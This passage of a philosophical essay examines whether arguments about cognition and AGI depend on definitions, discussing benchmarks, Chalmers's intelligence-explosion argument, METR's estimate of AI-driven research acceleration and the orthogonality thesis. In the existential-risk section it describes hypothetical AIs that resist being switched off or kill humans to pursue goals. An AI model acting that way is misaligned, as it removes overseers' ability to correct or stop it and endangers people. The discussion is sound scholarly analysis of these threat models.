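The bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* sometimes tumbles about at random and sometimes swims steadily towards food. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland argued that it must find the right direction by comparing the amount of food now with the amount a moment ago, because it is too small to compare the amounts at its two ends. They tested this by suddenly raising the concentration of an attractive chemical everywhere at once. Although no direction was now better than any other, the tumbling bacteria began to swim steadily, each in a direction that depended on how it had just been moving. They behaved as if they had been heading towards food, which makes sense if each one kept some trace of the earlier, lower concentration.

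Macnab and Koshland called this "memory", in quotation marks. Biologists have since become more willing to omit the marks. *Reframing cognition* introduces a collection of research on "basal cognition" in bacteria, other single cells, plants and animals without nervous systems. Other researchers think this use of "cognition" is so broad that it covers any sophisticated biological process.

### Eleven answers

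Bayne, Brainard and colleagues (2019), in *What is cognition?*, gave the journal *Current Biology* eleven separate answers to its question. The contributors work in philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and informatics. One case shows how far apart they are. Suppose a fly gets an electric shock whenever it meets a certain odour, and learns to avoid the odour. Here is how six of the accounts seem to apply:

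| Contributor | What cognition is | Is the fly's learning cognitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Byrne | All acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing of information | Yes |
| Thomas Suddendorf | All the processes that transform, store and use what the senses take in | Yes |
| Cecilia Heyes | In a liberal sense, handling information adaptively; in a conservative sense, reasoning | Yes in the liberal sense, no in the conservative one |
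| Lars Chittka | Processing that goes beyond responding to present stimuli, as in thinking and knowing | No, though the boundary is not sharp |
| Tim Bayne | Using concepts, which a creature can recombine and apply to absent things | Only if the fly has concepts |
| Barbara Webb | Using a model of the world to look ahead | No |

All six could accept the same description of what the fly does. If they did, their disagreement would be verbal, because it would disappear once someone banned the word "cognitive". Bence Ölveczky, a neuroscientist, had spent a month asking colleagues for a definition. One said cognition requires learning, another that it relies on spatial maps, and another only that it isn't a reflex. Ölveczky suggests neuroscientists seriously consider giving up the word.

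Heyes instead distinguishes two senses, L-cognition (liberal) and C-cognition (conservative), and gives an example of the trouble that comes from mixing them. Rooks can learn to drop stones into a tube of water to bring a floating worm within reach. They are certainly handling information adaptively, which is L-cognition. Heyes thinks a leading journal published the experiment because people took it for C-cognition, as if the birds had reasoned about water, when they may only have repeated what had got them food. Nicky Clayton, another contributor, thinks later experiments with birds of the crow family point to a combination of associative learning and something more. Heyes and Clayton seem to disagree about what goes on in the birds, and experimenters can investigate that without deciding what "cognition" means.

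### Allen's case for leaving it undefined

The philosopher Colin Allen argued in 2017 that neither scientists nor philosophers need to define cognition. On his account, "cognition" is an umbrella term for particular capacities such as learning, memory and decision making, and researchers test models of those capacities. Biologists treat "fish" in the same way. Fish do not form a single complete branch of the evolutionary tree, some are warm-blooded, and a few have placentas, but this doesn't stop biologists from studying them.

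Allen also thinks a strict definition could do harm by ruling out research in advance. When a honeybee colony needs a new home, scouts that favour one site signal scouts advertising a rival site to stop. Groups of neurons can settle on a decision by inhibiting each other in much the same way, and one kind of mathematical model applies to both. Researchers might have missed this similarity if they had first had to show that a swarm can have cognition.

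Cameron Buckner defends a rival view in *A property cluster theory of cognition*. Buckner argues that the properties psychologists test for when deciding whether an animal's behaviour is cognitive tend to occur together for a reason. If so, cognition would be a natural kind, and a definition could describe it. Allen replies that the reason might not be very deep. Radios, electronic fuel injection and adjustable wing mirrors also tend to occur together, because carmakers put them all in cars, and they share an electrical system.

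A better objection is that Allen only moves the problem from "cognition" to narrower terms. If "cognition" can stay vague because scientists actually study memory and reasoning, then those terms need to be clear, and the cases of Otto and the bacterium suggest that they aren't. Allen accepts that the same disputes can arise over memory but thinks this would be progress, because scientists have models of memory that have been tested. They can ask whether a model that explains Inga's recall also explains Otto's use of his notebook. This partly answers the objection. The patterns that Adams and Aizawa describe become evidence of how alike the two processes are, rather than a test of whether something is part of the mind. But the answer assumes that "memory" refers to something one model could explain.

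### An inherited list

People talked about memory, attention and reasoning long before anyone did experiments on them. Philosophers and neuroscientists use the term "cognitive ontology" for the list of capacities into which a science divides the mind. The inherited list may not match how minds are organised. *Time to dump the concept of cognition?* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2019) reports the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's view that many current models can be traced to dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate. Ölveczky similarly objects that neural circuits carry out particular algorithms, which will not necessarily match concepts borrowed from philosophy.

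Memory is the best-known case in which the old list proved too coarse. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is hard at first. Over three days he got much better at it, although he never remembered having done it before. The ordinary word "memory" therefore covers at least two capacities, and a person can lose one and keep the other.

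Milner could only discover this by testing Molaison's memory in the old, rough sense and noticing that the results were inconsistent. A poor list can help researchers make a better one, just as poor thermometers helped them make better thermometers. But the corrections come from human patients, and nobody knows whether the corrected list suits machines. A language model may reproduce thousands of medical facts from its training but retain nothing from yesterday's conversation, and the human categories don't describe that combination well.

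### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Levels of AGI*, DeepMind's earlier scale, left open how to measure progress from one level to the next. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the company's March 2026 framework, addresses this with a list of ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

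The researchers chose the ten faculties from work in psychology and neuroscience, including experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. They offer the list as a starting point rather than a definitive one, and expect that some human faculties may not matter for machines. They hypothesize that a system seriously weak in any of the ten will fail at some things most people can do.

In their scoring, a system first takes a wide range of tests for each faculty, with questions that developers have not seen and an outside party has checked. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education then takes the same tests under the same conditions. Finally, the researchers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives ten percentages and no total, which avoids the arbitrary weights in the single score that Hendrycks and colleagues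 calculate.

One of the profiles they describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Most people would fall short of this. Suppose that each of a person's scores is the sum of an ability shared across all ten faculties and a separate ability specific to one, and that all these abilities vary equally between people. Scores on any two faculties would then correlate at 0.5, which is close to the usual figure for mental tests. A person would be above the median on all ten only if their shared ability was further above average than any of their separate abilities was below it. Each of these eleven differences from the average is equally likely to be the largest, so only about one person in eleven would qualify. If the scores did not correlate at all, it would be one in 1,024.

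The choice of list also affects the results. Three of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use concern memory, while DeepMind puts knowledge of facts and memory for events together in one faculty. Suppose a system gets 98 per cent on questions about facts and 20 per cent on questions about a story from the day before, while a typical person gets 50 and 60. If DeepMind's researchers average the two scores, which they mention as the simplest option, the system beats the person at memory by 59 to 55, and the profile no longer shows how poorly it remembers events.

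Some of the boundaries are awkward too. Working memory appears under executive functions, and the researchers admit that learning and memory may be hard to test separately. They say they are interested in what a system can do, not how it does it, but they also say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, and that depends on how the system works. *Levels of AGI* left out physical tasks, whereas the new list includes control of a body or robot under generation. A language model without a robot could therefore match people at everything *Levels of AGI* covers but not at everything on the new list.

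The problem of Otto's notebook comes up again when they discuss tools. They think testers should evaluate a whole system, including any tools built into it. But a test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. They suggest giving human test-takers the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't settle whose ability the test measures. They recommend deciding such questions test by test.

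The framework is still mostly a plan. Good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce, and Google announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* together with a public competition to create such tests.

### What 445 tests were for

Zhu cites *Measuring what Matters*, in which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half came with evidence of construct validity. They searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts read the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

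About 22 per cent of the 445 benchmarks had no definition of what they were meant to measure. The reviewers judged that another 37 per cent had a contested definition, meaning that the quality has many possible definitions or no clear one, and that 41 per cent had a widely accepted one. These figures are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

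Reasoning was the most common target, at 18.5 per cent. Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems, as an example. Its creators said it probes informal reasoning but also requires reading comprehension. Models do noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they want anyone who treats it as a test of logical reasoning to justify that more clearly.

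Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the same problem in benchmark scores. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" name different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. When the researchers predicted models' answers to individual questions, treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities improved the predictions slightly less than treating two reasoning tests as separate abilities. A strong general factor could produce much of this overlap, and Desai and colleagues did not remove it.

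Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

A wrong label can have practical consequences. In BBQ, a test of social bias, a model might read, for example, that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then have to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. Companies often report no other measure of bias when they release a model, so a buyer may mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

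### Two tests of reasoning

Defeasible reasoning means drawing conclusions that further information can overturn. If Tweety is a bird, Tweety probably flies, unless Tweety turns out to be a penguin. *ArgGYM* (2026) introduces a test of this kind of reasoning and compares it with others, including one called DEFREASING. Two of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models scored as follows:

| Model | ArgGYM | DEFREASING |
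|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with its step-by-step thinking turned off | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.7% | 70.7% |

The second model's tiny lead on ArgGYM is effectively a tie, but it is nine points behind on DEFREASING. Two models can also score about the same on another test and differ on ArgGYM. With its thinking left on, Qwen3.5-27B was almost level with the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B on LogicBench, at 84.8 per cent to 84.4, but well ahead of it on ArgGYM, at 39.3 per cent to 22.4. The tests do have something in common, since two of the others ranked 12 model configurations much as ArgGYM did, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.70. But the answer to which Qwen model reasons better depends on the test.

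Desai and colleagues point out two possible explanations for such a result. One of the tests may be a bad measure of reasoning, perhaps because it rewards models for following a format. Or both may be good measures of different things that people reasonably call reasoning. A definition of "reasoning" would help researchers choose between these explanations, but only together with evidence about what the models do. Researchers could, for instance, give both sets of problems in the same format and see whether the difference remains.

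Even two models with the same score on the same test may differ a good deal. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared leading models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that pairs gave different answers to 16 to 38 per cent of the questions.

The scores are still meaningful. Qwen3.5-27B did better than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on DEFREASING's problems whatever "reasoning" means, just as the rooks got their worm whatever "cognition" means. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers can learn a great deal from such results without a definition, so the first premise of the emptiness charge is no more plausible for "cognition" than for "life" or "fish". It is riskier to infer from a good score on a test named after a capacity that a system has that capacity and will use it on a tax return or a medical diagnosis. Someone who argues that AGI has arrived because a model has mastered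 "reasoning" is making that inference, and needs to show that success on the test carries over to the other tasks.

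## Do the main arguments about AGI need a definition of intelligence?

The best-known arguments about AGI concern what would happen if it arrived, or why it never will, and nearly all of them use the word "intelligence". We can test whether an argument depends on a definition of the word by rewriting it without the word, as the method of elimination does for disputes, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Chalmers (2010) did this in *The Singularity* for the most famous argument, that intelligent machines would build still more intelligent machines until they were far more intelligent than people.

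### The last invention

The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything else.

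The first step follows from Good's definition, so nobody needs a theory of intelligence to accept it. If people built the machine, it can build something better than itself, since it can design better machines than people can. But an explosion takes many generations, and no definition can guarantee that each new machine will be a better designer than the one before, by enough to keep the process going.

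Chalmers made the later steps explicit. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
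3. **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, if there are no defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research.

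Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. For the extension premise, he argues that people will probably reach AI by a method they can keep improving, as they can improve a computer program. He gives ordinary reproduction as a counterexample, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

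The amplification premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who designed the first. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, no machine will ever be 22 per cent more intelligent than those people.

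A critic will ask what "10 per cent more intelligent" means. Chalmers admits that his three premises assume that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. If there is no such quantity, "AI+" and "AI++" make no sense.

### The explosion without intelligence

Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two other quantities. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, which means systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity that people care about and that increases with G. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then, unless something prevents it, G will explode and H will explode with it.

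He also gives a formal version. Let G(x) be the amount of G that a system x has, and G′(x) the largest amount in any system that x could create. G amplifies itself if two conditions hold:

- G′ is greater than G for people, so they can create something with more G than they have.
- Among people, their machines and those machines' successors, a system with *k* times as much G as another also has at least *k* times as much G′.

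Suppose people have 100 units of G and can build a machine with 110. That machine has 1.1 times as much G as people do, so it can build one with at least 1.1 × 110 = 121 units. The next can build one with at least 133, and so on without limit. The link between G and H can be looser, as long as for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it.

Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H a specific reasoning ability. It is reasonable to think that people can create systems that program better than they do, and that those systems could create even better programmers.

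Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give a talk on the subject in New York in 2009 and thought it was terrible. On the blog Rationally Speaking, he complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. When people in the audience asked about intelligence, Chalmers had appealed to an "unspecified quantity" called G, a set of cognitive capacities and a mathematical function connecting the two, without specifying any of them. Pigliucci also thought the qualifier "absent defeaters" made the argument trivial, because it reduced it to the claim that something is true unless something else makes it false.

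In the published paper, defeaters include only things that stop a system from using an ability it has, so the complaint about them doesn't apply. If AI+ systems turned out to be no better than people at designing machines, that would refute the argument rather than count as a defeater. The complaint about G is stronger, because "Something will grow, and something you care about will grow with it" means very little until someone fills in the blanks. Chalmers's example of programming ability fills them in, and the premises are then claims about programmers that could turn out to be false.

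There is a further difficulty, which Chalmers notices in the original argument. If the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another that ranks every system in the same order. Suppose each machine makes half as many mistakes as its designer:

| Machine | Mistakes per 100 tasks | Tasks done correctly | Tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 92% | 12.5 |
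| Second | 4 | 96% | 25 |
| Third | 2 | 98% | 50 |
| Fourth | 1 | 99% | 100 |

Progress across the same machines seems to be running out if we measure the percentage of correct answers, but exploding if we measure the number of tasks per mistake. The restated argument has this problem too. Although Chalmers mentions that one might ask for more, the formal definition requires only that a measure of G rank systems correctly, so almost any endless series of improvements, however small, is an explosion on some scale.

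So the claim that G will explode has little content until we specify H, which must be measured in units that mean something to people, such as the months it takes to develop a drug. The fourth machine is hardly better than the third for sorting holiday photographs, but twice as good for someone whose patients die when it makes a mistake. Pigliucci was right to ask for the missing details, but the argument has content once someone provides them.

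### The superteacher

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his earlier paper. Some commentators thought he had left out what really matters in intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, for example, emphasized understanding. Chalmers replied that the argument still works if we equate intelligence with understanding, because systems that understand more will be able to create systems that understand more still. But a person can understand a great deal about music and be hopeless at training musicians, so this step needs its own evidence for each new choice of G.

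The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, which is all the argument requires of H.

Another commentator, Selmer Bringsjord, had a precise idea of intelligence, but it didn't help. Bringsjord ranked systems by the class of mathematical problems they can compute, and argued that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a higher class, so they will never lead to AI++. Chalmers pointed out that mice and Einstein may all belong to the same class. If so, intelligence can differ enormously within a class, and Bringsjord's proof doesn't apply to those differences.

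Chalmers thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody by a teacher who had attended a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to be better at teaching than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion".

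Hardly anyone will expect a teaching explosion, in which teachers train ever better teachers. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and human brains limit how far the process could go. These doubts don't depend on "teacher" being a vague word. The same kind of doubt applies to machines that design machines, though their limits may be very different.

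In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) says that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to specify which quantity will grow. Thorstad takes that quantity to be general intelligence. He has some sympathy with people who question the concept, but he grants it for the sake of argument and disputes the predictions about growth instead.

One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas get harder to find, just as fish get harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Another objection is that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, they can make it at most ten times as fast. Thorstad also warns against extending curves into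 the future. A model from 1960 fitted the growth of the world's population well and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

None of these objections depends on what intelligence is. They apply equally to programming ability, and researchers can look for shrinking returns and bottlenecks in the work of AI companies.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, recently did this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

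METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although a rate near 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

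METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and is improving them at twice the old rate with it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

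These figures fill in most of what Pigliucci found missing. G is roughly the ability to help build better AI, and H is performance on well-specified tasks. METR didn't have to say what intelligence is to estimate the connection between them, and the result could have been different. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.)

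But the assessment doesn't establish the proportionality thesis. A car that has gone from 30 to 60 miles an hour may keep accelerating or may stay at 60. METR would have to repeat the measurement to tell which is happening at Anthropic. If the next generation of models raised the pace from 2 to 4, that would be good evidence for an explosion, while a rise from 2 to 2.2 would suggest shrinking returns. METR did find no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against Thorstad's prediction. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

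The choice of scale matters here too. "Twice as fast" means that the index gains twice as many points a year, but a point near the top may not represent the same improvement as a point lower down. Results in other units would also help, such as how many weeks of work a new model saves a researcher.

It is also unclear how far other abilities would follow. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. Chalmers had raised the same problem more generally, suggesting that an exploding capacity might improve calculation but not wisdom. He also considered an explosion in the ability to do science more plausible than one in the ability to be happy. Scores on AI benchmarks are strongly correlated, which is a reason to expect many abilities to rise together, but few of those benchmarks test anything like wisdom.

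### A charge of equivocation

A second well-known argument says that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In 2021 the philosophers Müller and Cannon argued that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives their version of it:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
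2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

An existential risk is a risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named (2) the orthogonality thesis. The usual illustration is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the whole world, including everyone in it, into paperclips.

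Müller and Cannon say that (1) is about general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people's performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and one of those domains is ethics. But (2) seems to be about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. It is easy to imagine an extremely skilful paperclip maker, but harder to imagine a machine that reasons about ethics far better than any person and still sees nothing wrong with killing everyone to make paperclips. If "intelligence" means different things in (1) and (2), then (3) doesn't follow.

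Müller and Cannon also describe a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would realize such things but never realize that killing people is bad, or that keeping promises is good.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. With the word "intelligence" removed, they might read as follows:

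1. Machines that are far better than people at achieving their goals in a wide range of situations are a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control them.
2. Such a machine could have almost any goal.

The phrase about achieving goals comes from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and means the same thing in both premises, so the charge of equivocation doesn't apply to this version. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) also explains the orthogonality thesis in terms of "instrumental rationality", which it distinguishes from having the right goals, so this version wasn't invented recently to escape the charge.

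Müller and Cannon can still deny the new (2) if they think that a machine this capable would reflect on its goals and choose better ones. Häggström accepts that it could reflect on them but doubts that it would usually change them. Suppose the paperclip machine considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current one.

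In some cases, a machine would have reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a pile of paperclips the size of a Swedish mountain. The paperclip machine agrees because changing its goal will leave more paperclips in existence.

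This account of how a machine would think is plausible but not decisive. People can understand ethics without acting on it. A successful swindler, for example, has to know what honest people expect. But Häggström admits that the reply assumes a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute.

Häggström also argues that they can be right only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent system can discover it, and anyone who discovers it is motivated to follow it. Philosophers disagree about all three conditions. Even if all three hold, people would be safe only if the true morality favours keeping them alive. Häggström concludes that this possibility lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The remaining dispute is about morality and motivation, and a better definition of intelligence wouldn't settle it.

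### Possible goals and likely goals

In the orthogonality thesis, the word "can" is less clear than the word "intelligence". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong version of the thesis from a weak one, because it is unclear what Bostrom meant by saying that intelligence and goals "can freely vary". The paper gives cases in which a machine would change its goal, but these cases depend on the machine's surroundings, so they refute only the strong version.

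Even the weak version is only the claim that dangerous goals are possible. A surgeon could also want to kill the patient, but nobody refuses an operation for that reason alone. Showing that the risk is serious also requires some evidence of how likely developers are to produce machines with dangerous goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to think that intelligence and goals don't vary independently in practice. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". That may well be true of animals, but developers don't produce AI by the same process. If a machine did acquire the drive to survive and grow that the paper finds in organisms, that would hardly make people safer.

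The first premise can also be weaker. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on an online forum, discusses whether the most dangerous AI would be general at all. Suppose an AI has social, spatial and scientific ability, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. An AI with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000, while one with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, the more specialized AI is more dangerous.

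The post invents these numbers to show what is possible, and its author still considers general systems the greatest worry. In the comments, a reader objects that an AI good only at something like designing viruses could be dangerous enough. The author answers that a narrow system has just one way to succeed, whereas a general system can look for the easiest of many. They can have this argument without saying exactly what general intelligence is, because they need only consider how many things the machine can do well and which of those are dangerous.

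### The argument that AGI is impossible

The same test applies to sceptics' arguments. The writer who called AGI impossible in The Hinternet later conceded that an AGI would only need to be able to learn any intellectual task a human can perform.

That concession undermines the essay's examples, which are things outsiders never get to observe, such as a private language that two lovers share in their bedroom or a secret ritual that a healer performs in the mountains of Madagascar. No machine could already know all of these, but no person could either, so by that standard people don't have general intelligence. If AGI only has to be able to learn, the examples prove nothing, because a machine might pick up the lovers' language if they let it listen, as a human linguist might.

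The author also admits to a second shift, which really is an equivocation. The essay defined AGI in terms of *intellectual* tasks, but it went on to discuss anything people do, including little boys who say "bow" instead of "cow" to tease their mother. The argument then went roughly like this:

1. An AGI can perform any intellectual task that a human can.
2. There are things humans do that no machine can do.
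3. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

The conclusion follows only if the things in (2) are intellectual tasks, and the teasing is meant to show how much of human life doesn't consist of such tasks.

The author leaves the argument unrepaired and claims instead that people rarely do anything for purely intellectual reasons. They want to become famous, find lovers or prove a cruel stepfather wrong. A boy who wins a world championship in adding four-digit numbers is full of nervousness and joy, and the author thinks his hormones have at least as much to do with it as his neurons. This may be true, but a pocket calculator gets the same totals without feeling anything, so we can't tell from people's motives for a task whether a machine could perform it.

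Only the author's warning about values survives. The author thinks the technology industry's idea of intelligence includes an office worker filling in spreadsheets but excludes the healer in Madagascar, and that people who accept this idea will come to value only what machines can do. One can share that worry and still expect AGI to arrive.

### Naming a capability

Another sceptic put the probability of AGI by 2043 at zero. An online reader responded with a version of the method of elimination, asking the sceptic to set aside the word "intelligence" and name a specific capability that machines would need to take over the world or wipe out humanity. It had to be a capability that machines had a good chance of acquiring within 500 years, but no chance of acquiring by 2043.

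The sceptic replied that questions about meaning are not trivial, and named planning and creativity as abilities that AI systems of that kind lacked. But the sceptic also said that the power to destroy humanity was largely a separate matter, since someone could connect an existing system to nuclear weapons. In saying so, the sceptic dropped the link between AGI and catastrophe that the reader had asked about. The reply also supports the idea that an argument about danger need not mention general intelligence.

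The discussion became more productive when the sceptic gave examples. In one, "it" refers to the cat in "The dog chased the cat but it got away", but more naturally refers to the dog if the sentence ends with "it tripped and fell". The sceptic had never found a language model that could reliably tell the difference. Another reader tried each sentence five times on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and it got all ten right.

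A second example gave the sceptic more support. GPT-3 was asked whether it follows, from the premises that the moon is made of green cheese and that cows chew cud, that the moon is made of green cheese. It does follow, because the conclusion is one of the premises, but GPT-3 kept answering that the moon isn't really made of cheese. Even after the reader supplied worked examples and asked for a step-by-step explanation, it got the answer right only about half the time.

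So the sceptic was wrong about one ability and right about the other, and finding this out took only a few minutes. But "GPT-3 is bad at elementary logic" is a much narrower claim than "there will be no AGI by 2043". To infer the second claim from the first, the sceptic would have to show that AGI requires the missing ability and that no system could acquire it by 2043.

### Which arguments survive

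| Argument | Without the word "intelligence" | What its supporters still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve itself explosively | Survives, if someone names the capacity that grows and a result that matters | That each generation of AI speeds up research in proportion, as a repeat of METR's measurement could help to show |
| Advanced AI poses an existential risk | Survives as a claim about machines that are very good at achieving goals | How likely dangerous goals are, and that moral knowledge wouldn't correct them |
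| AGI is impossible because of what people do in private | Fails | Nothing could rescue it, though the warning about values doesn't depend on it |
| There is no chance of AGI by 2043 | Needs a narrower claim about particular abilities | That AGI requires those abilities and that AI can't acquire them in time |

The argument that fails outright started from an explicit definition of AGI. Chalmers removed the word "intelligence" from the argument about an intelligence explosion, but that argument is still open.

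## What happens in practice when AGI is left undefined?

People arguing about AGI can replace the term with a more precise one when they need to. This is harder for people who rely on how others used it. A journalist reporting expert forecasts of AGI can't ask each expert what they meant, and a company that has signed a contract about AGI can't redefine the term on its own.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

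Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They wanted to know when machines would outperform people at everything, and they worded the question in two ways. One version was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The instructions for both were to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. The combined forecasts were:

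| Chance of arrival | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2027 | by 2037 |
| 50% | by 2047 | by 2116 |

These dates are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do the surgeon's job too. The 50 per cent date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, 2047. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also produced a gap of more than sixty years.

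Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave different dates for the automation of tasks and of occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties. Some may have pictured physical work only when they thought of occupations, and others may have ignored the instruction to disregard adoption. An occupation may also be more than a collection of tasks, since a nurse, for example, has to decide which task to do next.

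A missing definition can't explain the gap, because both questions included one that was clearer than most definitions of AGI. People can read a clear definition and still picture something else. The survey's forecasts also varied with how the question was asked, even among respondents given the same definition of HLMI. Some gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. Others gave the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away.

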